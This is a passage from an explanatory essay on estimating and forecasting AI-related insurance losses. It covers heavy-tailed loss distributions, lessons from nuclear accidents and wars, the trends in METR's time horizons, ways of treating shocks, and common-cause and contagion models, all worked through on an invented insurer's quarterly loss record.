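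These examples are not comparable measurements of loss. The Air Canada case ended in a ruling, the Wolf River figure is an allegation, and the wrongful death figures are forecasts. The Mythos example shows what a model could do if misused, not a loss that anyone has suffered. A sum claimed in a lawsuit is not a loss, because a court may dismiss the case or award less, and the parties may settle privately. Payments also depend on the defendant. Trout and colleagues base their wrongful death forecast partly on the defendants' wealth, so payments could rise simply because plaintiffs have started to sue richer companies.

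Using only resolved cases would understate the size of recent losses. Large, disputed claims tend to take longest to settle, so the resolved cases include too few of the latest large losses. An analyst needs to follow each year's claims until they close, or correct for the settlement delay, as the chain-ladder method does.

More use can also raise the largest observed loss without any change in severity. If losses follow a power law, the typical largest loss grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of losses. The invented insurer expects 6 large losses in its first year and 18 in its second. With α = 1 in both years, the median of the year's largest loss rises from $8.7 million to $26 million. The largest loss of the two years has a 75% chance of falling in the second. According to Trout and colleagues, US consumers filed about 800 AI lawsuits in 2025, up 140% in a year. With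 α = 1, that increase alone would make the typical largest claim 2.4 times as large.

A better test is to measure the share of large losses that are very large, which doesn't depend on the total number of losses. If α falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the share of losses above $1 million that also exceed $10 million rises from 6% to 13%. Four striking examples can't replace this test, but no public record of AI losses is complete enough to run it.

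The reasons to expect a heavier tail are more persuasive than the examples. People are giving agents more consequential tasks, and more than 80% of business deployments depend on just three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. A defect in one provider's model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. If the insurer counts each defect as one event, this concentration increases severity rather than frequency. Trout and colleagues say only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest risks. For now, an insurer should treat a lower tail index as a scenario it must be able to survive, because there isn't enough evidence to estimate how far the index has fallen.

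### Fewer nuclear accidents, with a heavier tail

Incidents per unit of AI use appear to be falling, but the tail of the loss distribution can still become heavier, as it did in nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) analyses the cost of accidents and smaller incidents throughout the nuclear industry. It measures cost in 2013 dollars, including property damage, clean-up, evacuation and lost output, and adds $6 million for each death.

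A study of nuclear power accidents found that the rate of events costing more than $20 million fell substantially from the 1970s, dropped again after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year. Severity changed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The median cost became about 3.5 times smaller, but the distribution of costs developed a very heavy tail, with a tail exponent α between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

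The 2015 preprint by Wheatley and colleagues compares 44 events before 1980 with 59 afterwards, all with losses above $20 million. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, and a test of whether both groups came from the same distribution gave a p-value of 0.015. The same test found no sign of a further change in severity after Chernobyl. The estimate of α stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as the loss threshold rose from $20 million to $1 billion, which is what a power law would produce.

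The evidence that typical losses shrank is stronger than the evidence that the tail became heavier. The preprint puts Chernobyl's cost at roughly $30 billion. With α = 0.55, only about one event in 56 would cost at least that much, so a group of 44 events would include none about 45% of the time. The lack of such an accident before 1980 is therefore weak evidence that the earlier tail was lighter. The researchers also chose 1980 after noticing a change in the data, so the 1.5% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They acknowledge that the industry may have reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if accidents had not become less costly.

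The researchers also argue that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events even larger than the power law for smaller ones would predict. This could happen if accidents run out of control once they pass a certain point. The radiation data provide some support. In the preprint, four of the 15 largest releases form a separate cluster, and a model with such a cluster fits significantly better than one without. The evidence for costs is weaker, with probabilities of around 10% in the relevant test. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but notes that the shape of the 20 largest losses weakens its tests. If the idea is right, it limits every method in this section, because a generalized Pareto model estimates the largest losses by extending the pattern of large but less extreme ones.

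The preprint's estimate of the average annual cost also depends on the cap. The estimate is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident costs ten times as much, and infinite if there is no cap.

Some nuclear experts object to this kind of analysis, arguing that every reactor is different and that the industry learns from each accident, so past accidents don't form a stable record for calculating probabilities. Wheatley and colleagues respond that insurers have repeatedly found regular patterns in the losses of firms that also learn and adapt. This is a fair reason to measure past losses, but it gives less support for projecting them forward. Their forecast gives a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, without accounting for any improvements made since Fukushima. *Reassessing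 the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a summary by the same researchers, adds that the forecast assumes a fleet of 388 reactors, mostly of older designs.

Safety engineers usually estimate nuclear risk by listing the ways a plant could fail and assigning a probability to each. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that this approach greatly underestimates losses. Defenders of the approach reply that the method is sound, but that many applications cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. These omissions seem serious, since Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, attribute 95% of the risk to factors that originate outside the system. They calculate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one in 300 years of operating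 the world's reactors.

The data have also improved. The original study relied partly on press releases and English-language newspapers. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues later assembled about 900 events in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, with help from expert reviewers, and found official sources for more than 90% of them. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* expanded the collection to 1,250 events and recorded the chain of failures behind each one. These records include many precursors, events that could have become serious accidents but didn't. They help researchers estimate how often accidents begin, but estimates of the cost of the worst accidents still depend on a handful of cases.

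## How the assumed trend changes the answer

The insurer's 24 losses support forecasts of the expected number of losses above $1 million in the following year that differ by a factor of four. This is despite the number seeming easier to forecast than the size of those losses, since each one counts equally towards it.

### Four forecasts from one record

The table extends the invented record of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 losses by four quarters under four assumptions about the trend. For each expected count, the last column gives the amount that the largest loss has a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding, if losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1 and no cap.

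| Assumed trend | Expected losses, next four quarters | 1-in-200 largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the full-record average | 12 | $2.4 billion |
| Constant, at the average of the last four quarters | 18 | $3.6 billion |
| Straight line | 30 | $5.9 billion |
| Exponential growth | 51 | $10.2 billion |

The straight line is a least-squares fit that rises by 0.74 losses a quarter. The exponential uses the log-linear slope of 0.264 per quarter found earlier. The power-law curve, which fitted the record almost as well, would give about 27.

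The exponential forecast alone has a rough 95% range of 18 to 147. Most of this uncertainty comes from the slope, which has a standard error of 0.10. Next year's losses would fall, on average, about five quarters after the average loss in the record, so an error in the slope shifts the log forecast by about five times as much. The slope therefore contributes about 0.5 to the standard error of the log forecast, and uncertainty about the level brings the total to 0.54. Since exp(1.96 × 0.54) is about 2.9, the range runs from 51 divided by 2.9 to 51 multiplied by 2.9. This range is for the expected count and excludes the chance variation around it.

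The upper end of the range is 96 above the central forecast of 51, but the lower end is only 33 below it, so averaging over the uncertain slope raises the expected count to 51 × exp(0.54²/2), or about 59. The insurer should use 59 in its capital calculation because the chance of a very large loss is nearly proportional to the average expected count.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

The full-record average describes the middle of the record, a year and a half before the middle of the forecast year. Averaging only the last four quarters shortens the gap to a year, but if growth continues, the resulting forecast is still too low by almost two-thirds.

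Forecasters of AI progress have made a similar mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits her January prediction that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. She called her forecasts much too conservative. The new estimate had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so on its own it was weak evidence about the pace of growth.

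The opposite error is to extend growth that is about to end. Perhaps the insurer's losses rose because its customers were adopting agents for the first time. If adoption finishes when the record ends, and losses stay at the latest fitted level of 6.3 a quarter, the forecast for next year is 25 losses instead of 51. The eight counts are the same in both cases, so the insurer would have to look at its customers' plans to tell which case applies.

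Leaving out exposure hides this problem. Suppose again that the customers' agents completed 40% more tasks each quarter, so losses per task fell by about 7% a quarter. Extending both trends gives 51 losses. The same model gives 27 if growth in use slows to 10% a quarter, and 75 if growth rises to 60%. Including exposure means the insurer must also forecast use, so the uncertainty remains. But an insurer knows how many policies it plans to sell and can ask its customers how much work they intend to give their agents.

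Growth also can't continue indefinitely. Suppose the insurer's customers could never produce more than 12 large losses a quarter, because at that point agents would already be doing all the work they are suited to. This ceiling lowers the exponential forecast only from 51 to 43 for next year, but from 147 to 48 for the year after. Ignoring such limits may therefore do little harm in a one-year policy but lead to large overestimates in a five-year plan.

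An analyst who chooses the window after seeing the data introduces a subtler bias. Suppose another insurer recorded 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 losses over eight quarters, also 24 in total. Fitted to all eight quarters, the log-linear model gives growth of about 7% a quarter, which could easily be due to chance, and a forecast of 18 losses. If the analyst decides that the rise began in the fourth quarter and fits the model from there, it gives growth of 42% a quarter and a forecast of 56. People looking for the start of a rise tend to pick a low point, which makes the growth after it look steeper than it was.

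### How the window changes METR's doubling times

Forecasts of AI capability use the trend in METR's time horizons more than any other. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizons, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which gives new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The growth factors below follow from these new doubling times.

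| Data window | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in one year, new tasks | Growth in two years, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 7-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 300-fold |

After two years, the shortest window implies horizons 23 times as long as the longest window does. The shortest window also has the least data. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the window since 2024.

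The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. Later data made little difference. Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

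Researchers who build on these numbers choose different windows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the trend since 2023, which implies sevenfold growth a year, because people have been applying frontier AI to research, the paper's subject, over that period. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the seven-month doubling time, which implies 3.3-fold growth a year, although its projection starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023. It is better to choose a window for a reason connected to the question than for no reason, but readers still need to know what result the other window would have given.

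Claims of acceleration also depend on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found, using Anthropic's own capability index, that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this with another baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

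Statistical tests for a change in the pace of progress need enough data from before and after the change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. It had only about a year of data on the fourth measure from before reasoning models, which it notes gave the test little power to detect a change.

### Errors at the end of the series

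In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how its modelling assumptions affect its horizon estimates. It had just corrected a mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths could lower the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by a further 25% to 40%, though METR regards this estimate as very uncertain.

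METR's horizon estimates can be sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than its real ones. The failures had made the fitted curve shallow, which raised the estimate for long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

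Errors in the estimates for the latest models affect the trend most because those models sit at the end of the line. METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released a year later. Those two points alone imply a doubling time of about 102 days. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 128 days.

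An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would distort the doubling time as well as the horizons.

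Even when time horizons are correct, equal proportional increases may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, so some of the faster growth in the windows that start in 2023 and 2024 may come from measuring progress in human time. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

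### Exponential or S-shaped growth?

An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, fitted one to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that growth had started to slow on 6 June 2025. The S-shaped curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They propose that reasoning, a technique introduced in late 2024, multiplied the ability of base models that were levelling off. If so, growth would end without further breakthroughs.

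Ge and colleagues' comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes or hours rather than in proportion, so the last few models dominate, whereas METR fitted its curve to logarithms. The S-curve also levels off at twice its value at the turning point. METR's old tasks put the best models of mid-2025 at under two hours, so a turning point by then implies a ceiling of roughly four hours or less. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling within days of the paper's appearance in February 2026. However, Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast, and their explanation for the growth could be right even though the fitted date of the turning point was wrong.

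METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when someone fits a curve that levels off to data covering only its rising part, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Curves that grow faster than exponentially are also sensitive to small changes in the data. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, found that an exponential explained 87% of the variation, a hyperbola 82% and a straight line 46%. The hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, and that date varied widely across resamples of the data.

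Newer measurements haven't settled the matter. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

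### Task length is not a failure rate

It would be a mistake to put METR's doubling time into a loss model as the speed at which failures become rarer. In METR's model, the chance that an AI with horizon h fails a task of length t is

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + (h/t)^β)

where β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* takes the 50% horizon to be five times the 80% horizon, which makes β about 0.86. With that value, an AI with a one-hour horizon fails half of all one-hour tasks. If the horizon grows 16-fold, it still fails 8% of them, so four doublings cut the failure rate by a factor of six. And if users respond by assigning tasks 16 times as long, the failure rate stays at 50%.

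Figures from real work show the same gap between horizon and failure rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On the curve above, this corresponds to a horizon about 3.4 times as long, but the failure rate fell only from 77% to 54%.

The level of the time horizon doesn't transfer well either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks, and about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Most failures on these tasks also cost very little, and the insurer counts only those that cost more than $1 million. The insurer can include time horizon in its regression as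 a measure of capability, but it has to estimate the coefficient from the loss record, and the sign could be positive or negative.

### Should the model have a trend at all?

Hydrologists have argued about this for almost two decades. Engineers design dams and flood walls from records of past floods, assuming that rivers vary within fixed limits. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had made this assumption untenable as the default for managing water. They wanted planners to use models whose probabilities change over time, informed by climate projections.

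Montanari and Koutsoyiannis replied in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity Is Immortal!* (2014). They accept that the environment is changing, but argue that every forecast must assume something constant, even if only the random variation around a trend, and that adding an unnecessary trend can make predictions worse. A stationary process can also stay above or below its average for a long time. Suppose that the failure rate has a fixed long-run average and keeps 90% of any departure from it each quarter. A departure then takes more than six quarters to halve, and the rate could easily rise throughout a two-year record before returning toward its average.

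In *Stationarity Is Undead* (2015), Serinaldi and Kilsby reanalysed published studies of three American rivers. They found that models with changing probabilities need not give more credible estimates of extreme floods once they included the uncertainty from extra parameters and from the choice of trend. Such a model assumes that the change will continue over the whole life of the structure, so they recommend it only when the analyst can identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change. Otherwise they would keep a stationary model and allow for persistent fluctuations.

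The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Milly and colleagues believed they had a mechanism, a warming climate, and the question is whether it predicts floods on a particular river well enough to justify assuming a trend there. The hypothetical insurer can observe a mechanism behind the growth in use, but not behind the 7% quarterly fall in losses per task.

Following Serinaldi and Kilsby, the insurer could keep the growth in use and drop the trend in the rate per task. If use continues to grow by 40% a quarter, the forecast rises from 51 losses to 73, and its 95% range narrows from 18–147 to 49–109. The new range overstates the precision of the forecast, because the calculation assumes that the rate per task is constant. A constant rate still seems a better starting point than a falling one, since the observed fall could be due to chance.

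### Has war declined?

When events are rare and vary enormously in size, even a long record may not reveal a trend. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history, and many scholars call the absence of war between great powers since the Second World War a "long peace". In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether chance could explain this peace. He fitted a model to the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, about one every two years, assuming that their frequency and the distribution of their sizes stayed constant. The sizes had a very heavy tail, with a tail index of about 0.5.

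He then simulated many alternative histories. In these histories, long quiet periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual, and neither were periods as violent as the three decades before it. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from two thousand years of data, finding no trend in the time between the largest conflicts. They also found that the average of past deaths considerably understates the expected toll of a large war, because the worst wars are rare. To keep that expected toll finite, they used the world's population as an upper limit on deaths.

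These results are compatible with an unchanged risk of war, but they don't show that the risk hasn't changed. Clauset acknowledges this and treats his result as a limit on how large any change could have been. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) used nearly the same wars in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, but modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the tail. They found evidence that wars had become less deadly, most likely from about 1950. The two sides disagree about whether the smaller wars, which provide most of the data, are evidence about the next world war. An AI insurer would face the same question if its many small losses declined while it had seen only one or two very large ones.

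### Forecasting with an uncertain trend

An analyst who can't tell which trend is right can average the forecasts from several. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, proposed weighting each method by how well it had predicted in the past. For the invented record, the analyst can refit each model before each of the last four quarters and forecast that quarter's count. The weights below are proportional to the probability that each model's forecasts gave to the four observed counts, assuming Poisson counts.

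| Model | Forecasts for quarters 5 to 8 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Observed counts | 3, 4, 5, 6 | |
| Full-record average | 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 | 1% |
| Average of the last four quarters | 1.5, 2.0, 2.8, 3.5 | 3% |
| Straight line | 2.5, 3.3, 4.3, 5.3 | 44% |
| Exponential growth | 2.8, 3.9, 5.3, 6.8 | 52% |

The combined forecast for the following year is about 40 losses. With equal weights it would be 28, because two of the four models assume no growth. The record nearly rules out those two but barely distinguishes the linear model from the exponential one. However, losses grew in all four test periods, so no model could gain weight by predicting a slowdown. The weights also depend on forecasts one quarter ahead, which are weak evidence of how large the errors will be a year ahead.

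A damped trend assumes that growth will slow. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) introduced a method in which each step of the forecast adds less growth than the one before. Applied to the logarithm of the rate, with b as the latest slope and φ between 0 and 1, the added growth is φb in the first quarter, φ²b in the second and so on. With φ = 0.8, the hypothetical insurer expects 40 losses next year and 57 the year after, compared with 51 and 147 without damping. The rate eventually levels off at about 18 losses a quarter. The analyst can't determine φ from eight rising counts, and so has to take it from longer series of similar losses or show the result for several values.

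The analyst also needs to state how far ahead any trend will be used. Under the exponential model, the top of the 95% range is eight times the bottom in the first year. In the second year the range runs from 24 losses to about 890, which is too wide to set a price or a capital requirement. The insurer could limit the forecast to one year and list conditions that would end it sooner, such as use growing by less than 10% or more than 60% in a quarter, or most of its customers changing AI models. An abrupt change of that kind needs to be analysed separately.

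## Separating shocks from the underlying trend

Suppose the last of the insurer's eight quarterly counts had been 14 instead of 6, so that the invented record of losses above $1 million was 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 14. Losses grew by about 32% a quarter over the first seven quarters, and the same growth would have led to 6.8 losses in the eighth. The insurer has to decide what the roughly seven additional losses mean for next year.

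### One jump, three forecasts

If the jump was a pulse, the insurer can ignore it and forecast from the first seven quarters alone. If it was a level shift, the rate is now 2.06 times what the old trend implied (14/6.8) and will keep growing by 32% a quarter. It is also possible that there was no single jump and growth was faster than the first seven quarters suggested, in which case a log-linear curve fitted to all eight quarters gives growth of 51% a quarter.

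| Reading of the last quarter | Next quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for the year | 1-in-200 largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 58 | $11.5 billion |
| Level shift | 18.5 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 43.0 | 119 | $23.7 billion |
| Faster growth | 16.9 | 25.5 | 38.5 | 58.0 | 139 | $27.7 billion |

The last column again assumes a tail index of 1 and no cap. Even the pulse forecast is a little above the 51 that exponential growth gave for the unaltered record, because it leaves out the last quarter, whose original value of 6 was slightly below the earlier trend.

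The pulse and level-shift models fit the first seven quarters with the same curve and match the last quarter's count of 14 exactly, so the record is equally probable under both and can't be used to distinguish them. The faster-growth model gives only 11.2 for the last quarter. The record is 2.7 times as probable under either jump model as under faster growth, but this is weak evidence for a jump because both jump models have an extra parameter used only to fit that one count.

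There may not have been a shock. If the insurer knew that the expected count was 6.8, the chance of a count of 14 or more would be 1%. But it estimated the trend from 18 losses, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the chance to roughly 10%.

The next quarter's losses will help distinguish a pulse from a level shift. Suppose the insurer initially considers the two equally likely. If nine losses follow, the probability of a pulse rises to 95%. If 15 follow, the probability of a level shift rises to 79%, while a count of 13 barely changes the probabilities. Distinguishing a level shift from faster growth takes much longer, because their forecasts differ by less than two losses next quarter and by one in the quarter after. The gap does not clearly exceed chance variation until the fourth quarter, when the forecasts are 43 and 58 losses, and by then the policies that the insurer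 priced on the forecast have expired.

### What can produce a jump

A shock can be a pulse, a level shift or a slope change. To predict which, the insurer needs to know what caused it.

| Mechanism | Example | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A defect in one AI model causes losses at nine companies | A pulse if the developer repairs the defect, a level shift if it doesn't |
| Contagion | One attack succeeds, and other attackers copy it | A burst that fades, unless each attack inspires at least one more |
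| Burst of reporting | A new rule makes companies disclose old losses | A pulse from the backlog, then a level shift if reporting stays more complete |
| Wider use or a new capability | Many customers give agents access to payments | A level shift or a slope change |

Losses can cluster through contagion, where they spread from one company to the next, or through a common cause, where they all come from the same defect. The two call for different responses because stopping an early loss prevents later ones only under contagion.

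A burst of reporting is the easiest shock to correct for, provided that each report gives the date of the failure. Suppose that only six of the 14 losses reported in the last quarter happened in that quarter, and that the other eight were older losses companies had just disclosed, two from each of the previous four quarters. By date of occurrence, the quarterly counts become 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 6. The growth rate is 28% a quarter, and the forecast for next year is 63 losses. An insurer that used the reporting dates and assumed faster growth would forecast 139.

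### Adding a known event to the model

When the analyst knows the date of an event that could have changed the rate, the simplest method is to add a term for it to the Poisson regression:

log(expected count) = log E(t) + a + bt + d × D(t)

For a pulse, D(t) is 1 in the affected quarter and 0 in all others. For a level shift, it is 1 from that quarter onwards. For a slope change, it counts the quarters since the event. The coefficient d measures the size of the effect. In the altered record, the pulse and the level shift have the same D(t), seven zeros followed by a one, so no calculation can separate them yet.

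Box and Tiao (1975) developed this approach in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*, where they estimated how much a new freeway and a rule on the composition of petrol had reduced smog in Los Angeles. Both changes came in 1960, so the model used a single term for them. The method also allows for an effect that fades. If the effect on the logarithm of the rate halves every quarter, the forecast for the altered record is 66 losses, much closer to the forecast with a pulse than to the one with a level shift.

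An intervention term needs a date from outside the data, because an analyst who picks the most surprising quarter and adds a term for it will nearly always find an effect. The term also needs several observations after the event. With only one, the estimated multiplier of 2.06 has a 95% range of 0.7 to 5.7, which includes 1, or no effect.

### Letting the data find the shock

State-space models don't require a date. They assume that the underlying rate moves a little in every period and that each count also contains temporary noise, so only part of every surprise carries over into the forecast. The discounted estimate from an earlier section is a model of this kind. With a discount factor of 0.7, altering the last count raises the estimate from 3.5 losses a quarter to 6.8, so it treats about a third of the surprise as lasting. This is a compromise between a pulse and a level shift, and at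 first it will be wrong in either case. To choose the share that carries over, the analyst needs a record long enough to show how much of past surprises lasted.

Changepoint methods estimate the date of a lasting change in the failure rate. The basic version tries each possible date, fits one rate before it and another after it, and selects the date that makes the observed data most probable. The analyst then has to apply a penalty for having tried many dates. Because estimating each rate requires enough data, the method is weakest for a change in the latest quarter, the change an insurer most wants to know about.

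A changepoint search can also find a break where there is only steady growth. The unaltered record rises smoothly from 1 to 6. A model with a single break after the fourth quarter, where it fits best, makes this record 23 times as probable as a constant rate does. Steady exponential growth makes it 52 times as probable and has fewer parameters. An analyst who compared the break only with a constant rate would look for a cause at the end of the first year.

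### Modelling a common cause

Counts alone seldom show that several losses had the same cause. Common-shock models therefore add a second stream of events to the ordinary one, made up of shocks that can each cause several losses. *Common Poisson shock models* (Lindskog and McNeil, 2003) sets out the general form, in which shocks arrive as a Poisson process and each has some probability of causing a loss at each company.

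Suppose a portfolio of 100 companies averages five unrelated losses a quarter. About once every ten quarters, a defect also appears in a shared AI model and has a 9% chance of causing a loss at each company. The overall average is 5.9 losses a quarter. A Poisson model with that average gives a 0.3% chance of 14 or more losses in a quarter. Accounting for the shared defects raises the chance to about 5%, so a quarter with 14 losses would be unusual but no reason to think that the underlying rates had changed.

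To use this model, the insurer has to know which AI model and version each company was running, and investigators have to record the defect behind each loss. If nine of the 14 losses are attributed to the same defect and the developer has repaired it, the insurer has good grounds for treating those losses as a pulse. It should still keep some allowance for the next defect, because a portfolio that has had one shared defect can have others. In this example the allowance is 0.9 losses a quarter, the average that the shocks contribute.

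### Contagion, and trends that look like it

A self-exciting process, usually called a Hawkes process after the statistician Alan Hawkes, describes events that make further events more likely. Its rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of events that arise on their own and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each event raises the rate by an amount φ that fades with time. The total area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. If n is below 1, every event that arises on its own leads to 1/(1 − n) events in total, counting itself. With n = 0.5, that makes two. With n at 1 or above, the process can grow without limit.

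Estimating φ requires the date of every event, to within a time much shorter than the delay between an event and those it triggers. Quarterly counts don't provide this, but Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching-ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, give a shortcut that uses only the mean and variance of the counts over long periods:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

The altered record has a mean of 4 and a variance of 18.3, so the shortcut, which assumes that μ is constant, gives an n of 0.53. That would mean earlier losses triggered more than half of all the losses in the record. But once the analyst fits exponential growth, the counts vary no more around the curve than independent losses would, so there is no excess variance to attribute to contagion.

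Filimonov and Sornette (2015) investigated this error in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They simulated independent events whose rate changed between periods, so the true branching ratio was 0. When they fitted a Hawkes process with a constant μ, the estimated ratio was close to 1, as if nearly every event had been a reaction to an earlier one. They were studying trading in financial markets, where other researchers had claimed to find a ratio near 1. The same thing would happen with AI incidents, because growing use makes them more frequent.

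The remedy is to include the outside causes in the model. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) did this for cyberattacks in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*. In their model, the rate of attacks rises after an attack, as in an ordinary Hawkes process, and also after someone publishes a new software vulnerability. They took the attacks from one public database and the vulnerabilities from two others. Choosing the vulnerabilities better cut the share of attacks attributed to contagion by nearly half. The model also has a second phase, which reduces contagion once companies have responded to an attack.

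An AI insurer could use the release dates of models and the publication dates of new attack methods in the same way. The method removes only the outside causes that the analyst lists, so its estimate of contagion is still likely to be too high.

### How mortality forecasters treated COVID-19

In 2020, actuaries who forecast death rates had to separate a shock from the underlying trend. The rates in their data had fallen for decades and then jumped in the final year.

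Mortality forecasting offers a precedent for separating shocks from the trend. The widely used model that Lee and Carter (1992) introduced in *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality* has a separate term for the 1918 influenza epidemic, so that the epidemic doesn't distort the trend. In *Modeling Mortality With Jumps*, Chen and Cox (2009) compared models with permanent jumps in mortality and models with temporary ones, and preferred temporary jumps for pricing securities whose payouts depend on death rates.

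In Britain, many pension funds and life insurers use projections from the Continuous Mortality Investigation, a body run by the actuarial profession. The 2020 version of its standard model gave that year's deaths no weight, and the 2021 version gave none to 2020 or 2021, which is equivalent to treating both years as pulses. But deaths in 2022 were still above the level the old trend implied, and by then it was hard to tell a long pulse from a level shift. The 2022 version gave that year's data a weight of 25%.

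A partial weight is a practical way to express doubt, but it changes the forecast a lot when the record is short. Giving the altered last quarter a weight of 25% produces a forecast of 89 losses, more than halfway from the pulse forecast to the level-shift forecast. The actuaries' projections moved far less because they had decades of data from before the pandemic.
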